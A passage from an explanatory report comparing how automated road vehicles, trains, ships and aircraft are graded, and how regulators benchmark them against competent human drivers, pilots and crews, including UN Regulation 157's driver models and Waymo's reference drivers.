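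The human role is the same in every use case. An operator on board or at a remote desk may confirm a manoeuvre while the vehicle is stationary, or request a move to a better spot at up to 6 km/h after an emergency stop, but may never drive the vehicle. A vehicle that also has a driver's seat can switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill, so a lorry driver who wanted to hand over on the motorway and go to sleep would have to stop first.

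The regulation treats a risk as "unreasonable" if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. A shuttle in a town centre must therefore pose no higher overall risk than a manually driven minibus doing similar work.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed the parking use case and left the other two unchanged. Valet parking no longer requires a vehicle that a person can also drive, and an ODD replaces the "predefined parking facilities" of 2022. The speed limit is 30 km/h, and the car must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. Read literally, this requirement covers a collision with a child who steps out from behind a pillar. Even with no delay before braking, a car braking hard from 30 km/h needs about five metres to stop, so it can meet the requirement near pillars only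 by driving much more slowly.

The Commission added these requirements so that it could lift a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, starting with valet parking. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the limit no longer applies to parking systems. Dividing Level 4 by use case let regulators lift the limit for the easiest use case without waiting for the others.

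### Grading one supply truck

Suppose an army truck carries water and ammunition along a dirt track to an outpost. It runs day and night in dry weather, at up to 50 km/h, with nobody on board. A soldier at the depot chooses the destination and spends six minutes of every hour answering the truck's queries, but never drives it.

Under SAE's rules, the truck has no level if the track is closed to the public. If villagers also use the track, the truck is Level 4 because it handles its own fallback and is limited to dry weather.

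Six minutes an hour is 10 per cent of the mission, which puts human independence at about 7 under ALFUS. A single vehicle that does some of its own replanning scores about 4 for mission complexity, and a track with occasional traffic and moderate risks scores about 4 for the environment. Another assessor's scores might well differ by a point or two.

Two road types in the 2024 taxonomy might fit an army truck's route. "Country" includes roads without lane markings, and "special" includes unusual surfaces and edges. Neither distinguishes a well-kept gravel road from a rutted track that the next storm will wash away, although that difference affects the truck's driving more than anything else in the code. The top readiness score requires commercial use, so an army truck can reach it only if regular military service counts.

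The three schemes respond to different changes in the truck's situation:

| Situation | SAE, on a public track | ALFUS | Betz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular supply runs | Level 4 | Mission 4, environment 4, independence 7 | Level 4, country road, night, dry, under 60 km/h, readiness 9 |
| Testing with a safety driver who never intervenes | Level 4 | No change | Readiness falls to 7 |
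| Supply runs under enemy fire | Level 4 | Environment rises to about 7 | No change, unless the maker lists "no enemy fire" as a special requirement |

Only ALFUS takes the enemy into account, and even there the assessor has to decide whether enemy fire adds to the difficulty of the environment, the mission or both. None of the schemes records that the truck's fallback ends with a stop, which may be its worst weakness because stopping under fire makes it a target.

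### Whether finer grades blur responsibility

SAE International objects that fractional levels blur who has to do what, which is a fair objection to ALFUS. A human-independence score of 7 means that people are busy with the vehicle for 6 to 35 per cent of the time. It does not show whether the truck will crash if the soldier leaves the desk, which the soldier needs to know.

The objection is much weaker against schemes that grade only the conditions. A passenger can sleep in either a 4-A or a 4-E vehicle, and Betz and colleagues keep responsibility in a separate field. The letters could be misunderstood, since a buyer might take 4-A for a better grade than 4-E, or suppose that it calls for a little supervision.

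Finer grading has other drawbacks. The 2024 taxonomy allows 216 combinations of road users, weather, light and speed, not counting road type or country. Most pairs of systems also cannot be clearly ranked. For example, a lorry that drives at 130 km/h on dry motorways is neither above nor below a taxi that drives at 50 km/h through city rain. Ranking them requires choosing weights, and the ALFUS group stalled at that step. A software update can also make a system's code out of date.

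A readiness of 9 shows only that a company runs a vehicle commercially, which doesn't mean that the vehicle drives well. The EU regulation is the only road scheme here that sets a safety standard by comparison with human driving.

The extra detail about conditions is still worth having. The person's role is best left as a single broad category, because people act on it in seconds. Conditions can be described at more length, because the buyers, regulators and crash investigators who need the description have time to read it. If a robotaxi's code specifies city streets, night and rain, an investigator knows to compare the robotaxi with people who drive in the city on wet nights.

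## Driverless trains, ships and aircraft

Regulators of trains, ships and aircraft distinguish the highest levels of automation by where people are and what those people can still do. They do not use operating conditions, which separate Level 4 from Level 5 on the road.

### Trains that need no lookout

Urban railways use Grades of Automation (GoA). The international standard IEC 62290 defines them by listing the jobs of running a train and assigning each to staff or equipment. At grade 1, a driver controls the train while equipment enforces signals and speed limits. At grade 2, the train accelerates and brakes by itself between stations, but a driver in the cab watches the track. Grade 3 has no driver, only an attendant on board who handles the doors and emergencies. Grade 4 has no staff on board, so equipment does these jobs too, with help from a control centre when something goes wrong.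 London's Docklands Light Railway runs at grade 3, and Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run at grade 4 since it opened in 1998.

At grade 3, the equipment takes over watching the track, which is probably the hardest job to automate. Grade 4 removes the attendant but doesn't change this job, since an attendant checking tickets in a carriage cannot see a fallen tree ahead.

Metros reached grade 4 without machines that could see like a driver. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) points out that metros run on isolated tracks, where physical barriers keep obstacles away. The trains travel in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, and many lines have platform doors that open only when a train is standing there. Vancouver's SkyTrain has no platform doors and instead uses sensors that stop the trains if something falls onto the track.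 Because signalling also keeps trains apart, a driver would have very little to look out for. Grade 4 metros therefore show that a railway can run without a driver's eyesight if its track is protected, but they provide no evidence that a machine can match that eyesight.

Main lines are harder to automate because they have level crossings, farm animals, falling trees and people taking short cuts. Germany's network is more than 30,000 kilometres long and will not all be walled off. Fraunhofer IKS's *safe.trAIn* describes a German project that studied AI obstacle detection for grades 3 and 4 on regional lines, where railways expect staff shortages. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain sensor set* describes another German project, which requires sensors and detection software "at least as powerful as a train driver". Engineers can test that requirement only if they know how well drivers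 see.

### How far ahead a driver can see

Tagiew and Balaji of the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, a federal institute, collected the published measurements of how far away train drivers notice people and objects. In German field experiments, drivers typically noticed a person on the track from 240 metres away by day, a car from 300 metres and a person in a safety jacket from 400 metres. At night all three distances fell below 60 metres. In Russian experiments in very clear air, drivers noticed an adult-sized target from 323 metres away on average, but individual drivers' results ranged from 147 to 600 metres.

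These distances are short for a train. At 160 km/h, a train that loses one metre per second of speed every second needs almost a kilometre to stop. With the same braking, and ignoring reaction time, a driver who sees someone 240 metres ahead can stop in time only if the train is travelling at less than about 80 km/h. At 60 metres, the limit is about 40 km/h.

Unsurprisingly, then, drivers prevent few collisions by looking out. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accident data from an unnamed European region from January 2022 to January 2024. It estimated that drivers can avoid about 28 per cent of collisions in good visibility (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40 per cent), but only about 12 per cent across all conditions.

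A machine could therefore match the driver and still hit most obstacles in its path. Digitale Schiene Deutschland also wants the sensors to work without significant impairment in heavy rain, fog, snow and darkness. That goes well beyond the human standard, since darkness alone cuts a driver's detection distance by three-quarters or more.

The German centre also paid for new measurements in the ATO-Sense project. Researchers put 43 qualified drivers in two simulators and recorded 711 reactions. Cubes 90 or 180 centimetres wide appeared about 800 metres ahead on straight track, in either the orange of German railway safety jackets or a duller brown. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw a cube while travelling at 40, 100 or 160 km/h. Because each cube appeared at a known moment, the researchers could measure reaction time directly.

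The drivers probably reacted faster in these tests than they would in normal service, because they knew that cubes were coming. On some routes eight appeared in about half an hour, whereas real obstacles are much rarer. The cleaned data also don't show how many cubes the drivers missed. A regulator who set a target from these data alone might reject a machine for being half a second slow without checking whether it misses one child in fifty.

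Accident and incident records would be more realistic, but Tagiew and Balaji note that railway operators rarely publish them. The centre's earlier ATO-Risk project used theoretical analysis, which Tagiew and Balaji describe as the least realistic available method, to produce a table of error probabilities for different kinds of obstacle detection.

### At least as good as the old system

French railway regulation has long required a new system to be at least as good overall as a comparable existing one. Engineers call this rule GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). The rule allows one risk to rise if others fall by at least as much.

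In an invented example, a metro line with drivers has ten serious injuries a year: six from falls off the platform, three at the train doors and one from an obstacle on the track. Its driverless replacement has platform doors, which prevent all six falls. Injuries at the train doors stay at three, and those from obstacles double to two. GAMAB compares total harm, so the new line passes with five injuries instead of ten, even though it is worse than the drivers at spotting obstacles. The rule also becomes stricter over time, because each safer line can serve as the comparison for the next.

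European Union law applies a related idea to main-line railways. Under Implementing Regulation 402/2013, a company can show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised codes of practice, estimating the risk explicitly, or comparing the new system with a "reference system" that has a record of acceptable safety. Tagiew and Balaji argue that a human driver can be the reference. The reference system must have similar functions and interfaces and operate in similar conditions, so a computer that takes over the lookout has to be compared only with a driver's lookout.

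Specialists agree that an ordinary colour camera is similar enough to a human eye for a simple comparison. A system with a different kind of input, presumably including laser scanners, must reach at least the same level of safety by another reference or another route. Approval is therefore easiest for cameras, even though they, like human drivers, have trouble seeing in the dark.

Cogan and Bosch, who with colleagues tested the 43 drivers, acknowledge that using a human as the reference means assuming that railways with drivers are already safe enough. This is a fair assumption about railways as a whole. But much of their safety comes from signals and automatic train protection, so a regulator can learn little from the system's good record about whether the driver's lookout is good enough.

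### Who commands a ship without a crew

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, began reviewing its rules for autonomous ships in 2018 and sorted the ships into four degrees of autonomy. A degree 1 ship has some automated processes and a crew on board. A degree 2 ship is controlled remotely but still carries a crew. A degree 3 ship is controlled remotely and has no crew on board. On a degree 4 ship, the operating system makes the decisions.

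Degree 3 is not equivalent to SAE's high automation, because a ship with no crew might have hardly any automation if a person on shore steers it all day. SAE likewise counts someone who drives a car remotely as its driver. At degree 4, a machine makes the decisions instead of a person, but the ship might still be confined to one calm fjord.

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), adopted since then, uses "modes of operation" as categories instead of the degrees. These modes describe whether each function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether anyone is on board. The mode can change during a voyage. For example, people might plan the route, an automated system might watch for traffic in open water, and someone on shore might steer near a port. The Defense Science Board recommended a similar approach for drones when it objected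 to giving a whole mission one level.

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code in May 2026. The voluntary code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out a plan to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

The code requires every ship to have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode and has the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre if nobody is on board, but must be on the ship if anyone else is. An autonomous system that draws up a voyage plan needs the master's approval before using it. The override for the navigation system must be simple, immediate and independent of that system. The code expects the crew or remote operators to "always be able and prepared to take over".

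That last requirement resembles SAE's Level 3, where the user must be ready to take over, but the ship must also have its own fallback. The code gives the whole ship an "operational envelope", much like an operational design domain (ODD), and each system on board has a separate ODD. If one camera fails but the ship can still work within its envelope, the ship is in a "degraded state" and may carry on. If it leaves the envelope, it must enter a fallback state that its designers chose in advance, and if that fails too, a contingency plan begins. A ship that loses communication after a security incident must stay in its fallback state until contact returns, and its master is responsible for it during that time, even if he or she cannot reach it.

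IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records several reservations. One delegation thought there was too little experience to decide whether a remote centre could count as part of a ship's bridge, though the voluntary code lets national authorities treat it as one. The Cook Islands worried about the effect on seafarers, especially those from developing countries. The committee agreed to collect experience with the code but ran out of time to decide how, and left that to its December 2026 session.

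The code's overall standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". It gives no accident rate, and conventional ships range from well-run new tankers to neglected old freighters. The company seeking approval agrees the detailed criteria with its national authority, so two countries could reasonably set different requirements for identical ships.

### Lookout and good seamanship

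An autonomous ship must also obey the international collision regulations of 1972, known as COLREG. The US Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* reproduces them. Rule 5 requires a proper lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". Cameras and microphones can arguably provide the sight and hearing, and radar already counts as another available means. However, Rule 7 warns against relying on "scanty radar information", and Rule 6 notes that radar may miss small boats and ice, so a ship that navigated by radar alone would struggle to comply.

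Good seamanship is harder to write into software. Rule 8 requires it whenever a ship acts to avoid a collision, and under Rule 2 nobody escapes blame for neglecting a precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" may require. Rule 2 also allows for cases where a ship must depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Suppose a cargo ship has right of way over a motorboat crossing from its port side, but the boat's crew are busy on deck and plainly haven't looked up. An experienced officer would not hold course until the last moment. A program has to recognise that the crew are not paying attention and decide when that justifies giving up the ship's right of way.

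Rule 8 also requires changes of course to be large enough for another ship to notice, and discourages a series of small ones. A computer programmed to minimise fuel use might make small corrections instead, which could keep the ships far enough apart but leave the other crew unsure what the ship was doing.

Lawyers disagree about whether a crewless ship can comply with the collision regulations. *The collision regulations and autonomous shipping*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, reports debate over Rules 2, 5 and 8, and over how Rule 18 treats a vessel "not under command", which other ships generally have to keep clear of. The term covers a vessel that cannot manoeuvre because of some exceptional circumstance, so an autonomous ship in working order does not qualify merely because nobody is on board. The MASS Code also rules out any privilege for autonomous ships over conventional ones.

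Porathe, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, asks whether autonomous ships need numerical rules. A minimum passing distance would give testers something definite to check. But a distance that is safe for a small ferry may be dangerous for a tanker, and officers on other ships would still judge by custom. The new code does not settle the question, since it specifies only that changes of course or speed be "timely".

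### Aircraft and the one-in-a-billion target

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI systems by how they share work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems cooperate or collaborate with one. In the proposed third issue of its concept paper, the agency describes Level 3, "advanced automation", as opening the way to operations where the human user is present only remotely or not at all. According to a personal essay by mefby, a person at Level 3A safeguards the system from a distance and can step in when alerted, while no human takes part at Level 3B.

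A 3A aircraft is closer to a Level 3 car if it needs the remote person's help to land after a failure, and closer to a Level 4 car if it can land safely when nobody answers the alert.

The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA's first proposal prepares the industry for Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety, but that expectation does not settle how to certify a machine that replaces the pilot.

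Existing certification rules for large aeroplanes don't compare equipment with a person. They rank each possible failure by its consequences and set a maximum probability for it:

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: much smaller safety margins, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
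| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

A single failure must also never cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The targets are looser for small aircraft. For the simplest single-engine aeroplanes, American guidance accepts a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure per hour.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from old accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which allowed each failure once per billion flight hours. The target began as a comparison with aircraft that people flew, but it left out accidents that the pilots caused.

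That omission matters when software takes over the pilot's decisions. Suppose that pilots' mistakes caused half of the accidents in those records. Pilots would have caused one serious accident every two million hours, which is 500 times the rate allowed for a single catastrophic failure. The comparison is a little unfair, because the target covers one kind of failure and pilots make many kinds of mistake. But even if there were 50 equally common kinds, each would occur at ten times the permitted rate. An automated pilot held to the equipment standard would therefore have to be far safer than a human pilot.

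Test flights could not run long enough to measure a failure rate of one in a billion hours, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in 10 billion. This method works for components that fail from wear, but two copies of a neural network trained on the same pictures will probably misread the same runway lights at the same moment. Multiplying their error rates would then greatly underestimate the chance that both are wrong.

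Under EASA's approach to AI, as mefby explains, each system also receives an assurance level based on how much damage its failure could do. The agency can therefore demand more careful development and checking of a system that flies the aircraft than of one that suggests maintenance tips.

### Aboard, ashore or able to override

The same machine can rank differently under these schemes. Consider one that carries nobody, makes its own decisions and has a supervisor in a distant control room who can stop it:

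| Scheme | What separates the top two steps | Where the supervised machine belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Rail grades 3 and 4 | Whether staff are on board | Grade 4, the top |
| IMO degrees 3 and 4 | Whether people or the ship make the decisions | Degree 4, the top |
| EASA levels 3A and 3B | Whether a remote person safeguards the system | Level 3A, one step below the top |

Only EASA's top level removes the supervisor. IMO's code always requires a ship to have a master who can intervene. A fully automated metro normally has a control centre too, although its staff may be watching dozens of trains.

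A remote override is more useful when danger develops slowly. Two ships in open water may have many minutes before they meet, enough for someone on shore to study the radar picture and change a ship's course. A train at 160 km/h covers 240 metres in under six seconds. A supervisor who has to notice an alarm, find the right camera and work out what is on the track will usually be too late, so the train's own equipment has to start braking without waiting for a command.

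## The UN lane-keeping rule's model of a competent driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) uses a set of formulas to describe a competent driver. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. These are Level 3 systems, so a person has to be ready to take over. The first version, from 2021, limited them to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself during an emergency stop.

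The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and the formulas help testers decide which collisions are preventable. A tester simulates how a competent and careful human driver would respond to a dangerous situation. The system must avoid any crash that the simulated driver avoids. If the simulated driver crashes, the situation counts as unpreventable, and a system that also crashes there has not broken the rule. The United Nations still expects systems to avoid some of those crashes.

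The simulated driver's skill therefore sets the difficulty of the test. If the simulated driver is too slow, the machine can pass despite crashes that a real driver would have prevented. One that is too quick requires the machine to do better than any person could.

The regulation applies this method to three situations: a cut-in, where another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead; a cut-out, where the vehicle in front leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle; and sudden braking by the vehicle in front. Testers can use two driver models as guidance.

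### Model 1 in a cut-in

Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h, and a van in the next lane, doing 54 km/h, starts to move across. The car is closing on the van at 10 metres per second. Under performance model 1, the simulated driver responds as follows:

1. All vehicles wander a little within their lanes, so the driver ignores the van until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane.
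2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow down.
4. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. This is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a van 30 metres ahead is 3 seconds away.
5. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², which is an emergency stop on a dry road.

The driver never steers. To avoid the van, the car has to lose 10 metres per second before the gap closes, and the distance it needs has three parts:

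- Delay before braking: 10 × (0.4 + 0.75) = 11.5 metres.
- Build-up of braking: 10 × 0.6 − (7.59 × 0.6²) / 6 = 5.5 metres, by which time the closing speed has fallen to about 7.7 m/s.
- Full braking: 7.7² / (2 × 7.59) = 3.9 metres.

Avoiding the crash takes about 21 metres in total, and more than half of that passes before the car begins to brake. If the van leaves its wandering zone 25 metres ahead, the crash is preventable and the system must avoid it, but at 15 metres the crash is unpreventable.

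The main text of the regulation also has a binding formula for cut-ins by slower vehicles. The system must avoid the crash if the time to collision is greater than the closing speed in m/s divided by 12, plus 0.35 seconds. At 10 m/s that is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The gap is shorter than model 1's partly because the formula allows a machine much less time to react. The formula also measures the gap later, when the van's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the line. It applies only if the van's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

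Model 1's two-second condition keeps the simulated driver from braking hard for a distant vehicle, but it fails at high speed. Under the model's figures, braking that starts 2 seconds before impact is enough only up to a closing speed of about 93 km/h. Suppose a lorry pulls out at 30 km/h in front of a car doing 130 km/h. The simulated driver doesn't brake until the lorry is 56 metres away, but needs 59 metres to slow down enough, so the car hits the lorry even if it pulled out half a kilometre ahead. A real driver would have slowed down long before. The annex illustrates cut-ins only at speeds up to 60 km/h, where this problem cannot arise. At higher speeds the binding formula partly makes up for this, since it requires the system to avoid the lorry at any gap over 74 metres.

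### Braking in proportion to the risk

Performance model 2, the Fuzzy Safety Model, came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It uses fuzzy logic, which replaces a yes-or-no judgement with a degree between 0 and 1, so the simulated driver can brake gently for a small risk and hard for a large one.

The simulated driver begins by checking whether, at present speeds, the van will reach the car's path before the car has passed it. If so, the model calculates two scores from the gap:

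- The proactive score assumes that the van might brake as hard as it can. The score is 0 if the car could still stop behind it with comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and some room to spare, and 1 if even the car's maximum of 6 m/s² would not be enough.
- The critical score assumes that the van keeps its speed. It is 0 if comfortable braking would prevent a collision, and 1 if maximum braking would not.

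While the critical score is 0, the driver brakes at 4 m/s² multiplied by the proactive score. Once the critical score rises above 0, the driver brakes at 4 m/s² plus up to another 2 m/s². In either case, braking starts after a 0.75-second delay.

With the same car and van, a gap of 80 metres gives a proactive score of about 0.17 and braking of 0.7 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice. A gap of only 18 metres gives a critical score of 0.48 and braking of about 5 m/s². Model 1's driver would do nothing until the gap was under 20 metres.

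This caution can make the simulated driver brake unnecessarily. Suppose the van is 80 metres ahead and 1.6 metres to the side, drifting towards the car's path at 0.2 metres per second. The van would reach that path in 8 seconds, but the car would need about 9 seconds to pass it, so the simulated driver brakes. Most real drivers would assume, usually correctly, that the van was only wandering in its lane.

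### A test on 38 near-crashes

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) published the first test of either model on real emergencies. They tried both models on near-crashes from SHRP2, an American project that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving on public roads over two years.

A search of the SHRP2 database produced 685 dangerous cut-ins, only three of them crashes. An earlier master's thesis had reviewed 209 of the near-crashes and kept 51. It left out cut-ins in crawling traffic, on bends, with little real danger or with a distracted driver. It also left out those where the driver swerved instead of braking, since the UN models can only brake. Olleja and colleagues dropped another 13 because the video was poor or the start of the driver's braking was unclear, which left 38.

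The researchers reconstructed each event by marking the other vehicle's position by hand in the video. They then removed the real driver's braking and kept the car at a constant speed until the model being tested triggered braking. The other vehicle always repeated its original path. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

Model 1's driver did not brake in four events, none of which led to a crash. In the other 34, model 1 braked later than the real driver 79 per cent of the time, and the median difference was 0.5 seconds. It crashed in three events where the real drivers had avoided a crash, and in all three the other vehicle moved sideways quickly. Model 1 allows the same 1.15 seconds whether a vehicle drifts or darts across, although research on rear-end emergencies shows that people react faster when a threat is more urgent.

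The Fuzzy Safety Model had no crashes. It braked earlier than the real driver in 74 per cent of the 38 events, with a median difference of 0.7 seconds. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

These results count against the models only if the people in the sample drove no better than a competent and careful driver would. Olleja and colleagues considered several biases and believe that, on balance, the sample represents average drivers or somewhat worse ones. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, compared with about a third of American licence holders, and young drivers tend to notice hazards later. SHRP2 identified most of its near-crashes from harsh braking or swerving, so it would have missed drivers who saw the danger early and eased off, as well as those who never noticed it and were lucky. Leaving out distracted drivers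 made the sample safer, while leaving out the mildest events probably made it less safe.

If they are right, a competent and careful driver should have braked earlier than these people did, but model 1 braked later. That is strong evidence against model 1, at least for fast cut-ins. The three crashes are too few to show how often the model would fail, but the timing result does not depend on them.

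The Fuzzy Safety Model is harder to judge, because a careful driver would also have braked earlier than the people in the sample. Olleja and colleagues think it brakes too early. In their example, a vehicle drifts slightly, then swerves into the lane a second or two later. The simulated driver has already slowed down because of the drift and avoids the crash, so the test counts the crash as preventable, although a good human driver might have ignored the drift and crashed. A maker could fairly complain about such a test, but the public would lose little if the machine passed it. Needless braking is the more practical worry, since it can annoy passengers and surprise the drivers behind.

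### Missed crashes against false alarms

In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), Mattas, Albano and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre had earlier compared four models on ordinary traffic. One was their own Fuzzy Safety Model. The other three were model 1, the regulation's binding cut-in formula, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Intel and Mobileye for keeping safe distances.

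The data came from drone recordings of German motorways. They contained 99 severe cut-ins, in which the time to collision fell to 5 seconds or less. There were no crashes, so a good model should classify all 99 as preventable. To count false alarms, Mattas and colleagues also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles in neighbouring lanes that never crossed a lane marking.

| Model | Real cut-ins wrongly classed as unpreventable, out of 99 | Pairs in which the model braked needlessly |
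|---|---|---|
| Binding cut-in formula | 14 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cut-ins that the formula and model 1 classed as unpreventable, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s². They had seen the other vehicle coming and slowed down early, which neither model allows for. This is the best argument for including anticipation in the test.

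The Fuzzy Safety Model braked needlessly in about 6 per cent of the pairs, but usually gently. RSS had far fewer false alarms but braked hard in each one. In some simulated cut-ins, RSS caused a crash because the car braked when it could have passed safely by keeping its speed.

The comparison doesn't apply exactly to the current regulation. Mattas and colleagues set comfortable braking at 3 m/s² in the Fuzzy Safety Model, while the regulation uses 4 m/s², which lets the driver wait longer before braking and would probably reduce the false alarms. They also describe model 1's driver as waiting until the other vehicle has moved a fixed 0.72 metres beyond its wandering zone, whereas the current text specifies 0.4 seconds. These match only at a sideways speed of 1.8 metres per second. At 0.6 metres per second, covering the distance takes 1.2 seconds, so some of model 1's nine errors may come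 from this difference.

The United Nations added the Fuzzy Safety Model to the regulation but kept model 1. The annex doesn't rank the two models, although they can produce different results for whether a slow cut-in is preventable.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its robotaxi software with a simulated driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". This driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo (2022) describes it as better than the typical human driver, and the company's researchers acknowledge that no real person is always this attentive.

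NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes obvious. Suppose the car ahead begins to brake. The driver initially expects it to keep going, and changes that belief as evidence builds up. Analysts mark the moment of the first surprising sign and the moment when the evidence is complete, and call the interval between them the ramp-up time. They then fit a straight line to real crashes and near-crashes in which drivers had their eyes on the road:

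response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The simulated driver responds quickly to a car that brakes hard, because the ramp-up time is short, and later to one that slows gradually. Model 1 lacks this sensitivity to urgency. Once NIEON responds, it reaches full braking of 8.3 m/s² in under 0.3 seconds, about half the time model 1 takes, and it can also swerve.

According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo makes the test stricter or easier by choosing the intercept. Lowering it by 0.2 seconds gives a driver closing at 10 m/s two more metres to brake. Waymo says it bases the choice on the level of risk it considers acceptable, which means the company sets its own pass mark.

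In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used NIEON to study fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo first released the study in 2022. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of the city's 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. The researchers left out vehicles and roads that Waymo's service did not cover, such as motorways, and replaced one of the original drivers with the company's software.

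In 16 simulations, another road user did something unexpected and the software had to brake or steer urgently. The software prevented 12 of these crashes and NIEON prevented 10. Compared with the original crashes, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent and NIEON by 84 per cent. A difference of two crashes in 16 is too small to show that the software is generally better at preventing crashes. Both would have done much better than the original drivers, many of whom were impaired, according to the police.

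Scanlon and colleagues started NIEON at the speed and position that Waymo's software had when the conflict began, so that they could compare emergency responses alone. This helps NIEON if the software approached a junction slowly and carefully. But if the software had put itself in a bad position, NIEON would start there too, and a crash by NIEON would make the software's crash look unavoidable. The study therefore cannot show whether a good driver would have got into the conflict at all.

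### Reference drivers that can plan ahead

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated driver that chooses when and how to respond. The model is based on active inference, a neuroscience theory that people act to avoid unwelcome surprises.

The simulated driver judges distance and speed from how large another vehicle looks and how fast its image grows, and cannot detect very slow growth. The driver imagines many paths that the vehicle might take, and initially gives more weight to those that obey the rules of the road. If the vehicle breaks a rule, for example by crossing into the wrong lane, the driver gives more weight to paths that involve further violations. The driver makes a new plan once accumulated surprise passes a threshold. Moving a foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

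Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's settings by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then used the same settings for a car that fails to give way at a junction. The model reproduced many features of people's responses in earlier studies, including their timing and the choice between braking and swerving.

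Waymo (2026) calls its version ReD, for "Reference Driver". Unlike NIEON, it doesn't need people to mark moments of surprise, so Waymo could run it on thousands of situations. It can also slow down before a conflict develops, which could fix the problem of starting from the software's own position. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can check how the research model behaves.

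Waymo presents ReD as a model of a careful and competent driver, but the published research tested whether it behaves like people in general, including in driving simulators. A model that accurately reproduces ordinary drivers will also reproduce their slowness, so someone still has to decide how much better than ordinary the reference driver should be.

*Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes learning the reference driver from large amounts of recorded human driving within the system's intended operational design domain (ODD). The benchmark would then reflect real roads and could also cover how smoothly a car drives. But Schumann and colleagues note that such recordings contain few emergencies, which makes it hard for a model to learn realistic collision avoidance from data alone.

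### What a pass can certify

At the speeds and distances tested, a system that passes one of these tests avoids every crash that a competent driver would avoid according to a stated formula. Another laboratory can repeat the test and should get the same result, which would be much harder if a panel of experts judged each crash. The test also gives engineers a definite target.

Mattas and colleagues acknowledge that requirements of this kind give little indication of how many accidents a system would avoid compared with a person. A car could handle every cut-in as well as the simulated driver and still crash more often than people do, because it provokes more cut-ins or makes mistakes in situations nobody simulated.

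The UN models also assume a dry road, with braking figures based on a road friction of 1.0. The UN text mentions factors such as friction, curves and lighting only as ones that testers "could" add. On packed snow, where a car might brake at only 0.2 g, model 1's driver would need about 40 metres to avoid the van instead of 21.

If the formula used the lower friction, a collision with a van that cut in 30 metres ahead on snow would count as unpreventable, and the system would be excused. But a careful driver would have slowed down when the snow started and might have needed far less than 40 metres. Both UN models take the car's speed before the cut-in as given, so they can't be used to judge whether it was driving too fast for the weather. The regulation requires systems to adapt their speed to the conditions, but it doesn't use the models to decide what speed is right.

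The starting distance can also favour the simulated driver. The annex's examples of cut-outs and sudden braking assume that the car follows 2 seconds behind the vehicle in front. At 60 km/h, the regulation allows an automated car to follow 1.6 seconds behind, which leaves it almost 7 metres less room than the driver it has to match.

The UN models cover only three situations on motorway-like roads. A Level 4 robotaxi also has to deal with cyclists, junctions and children near parked cars, so its regulator would need a simulated driver that could handle many more situations.

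## The human standard in UN and British rules for driverless vehicles

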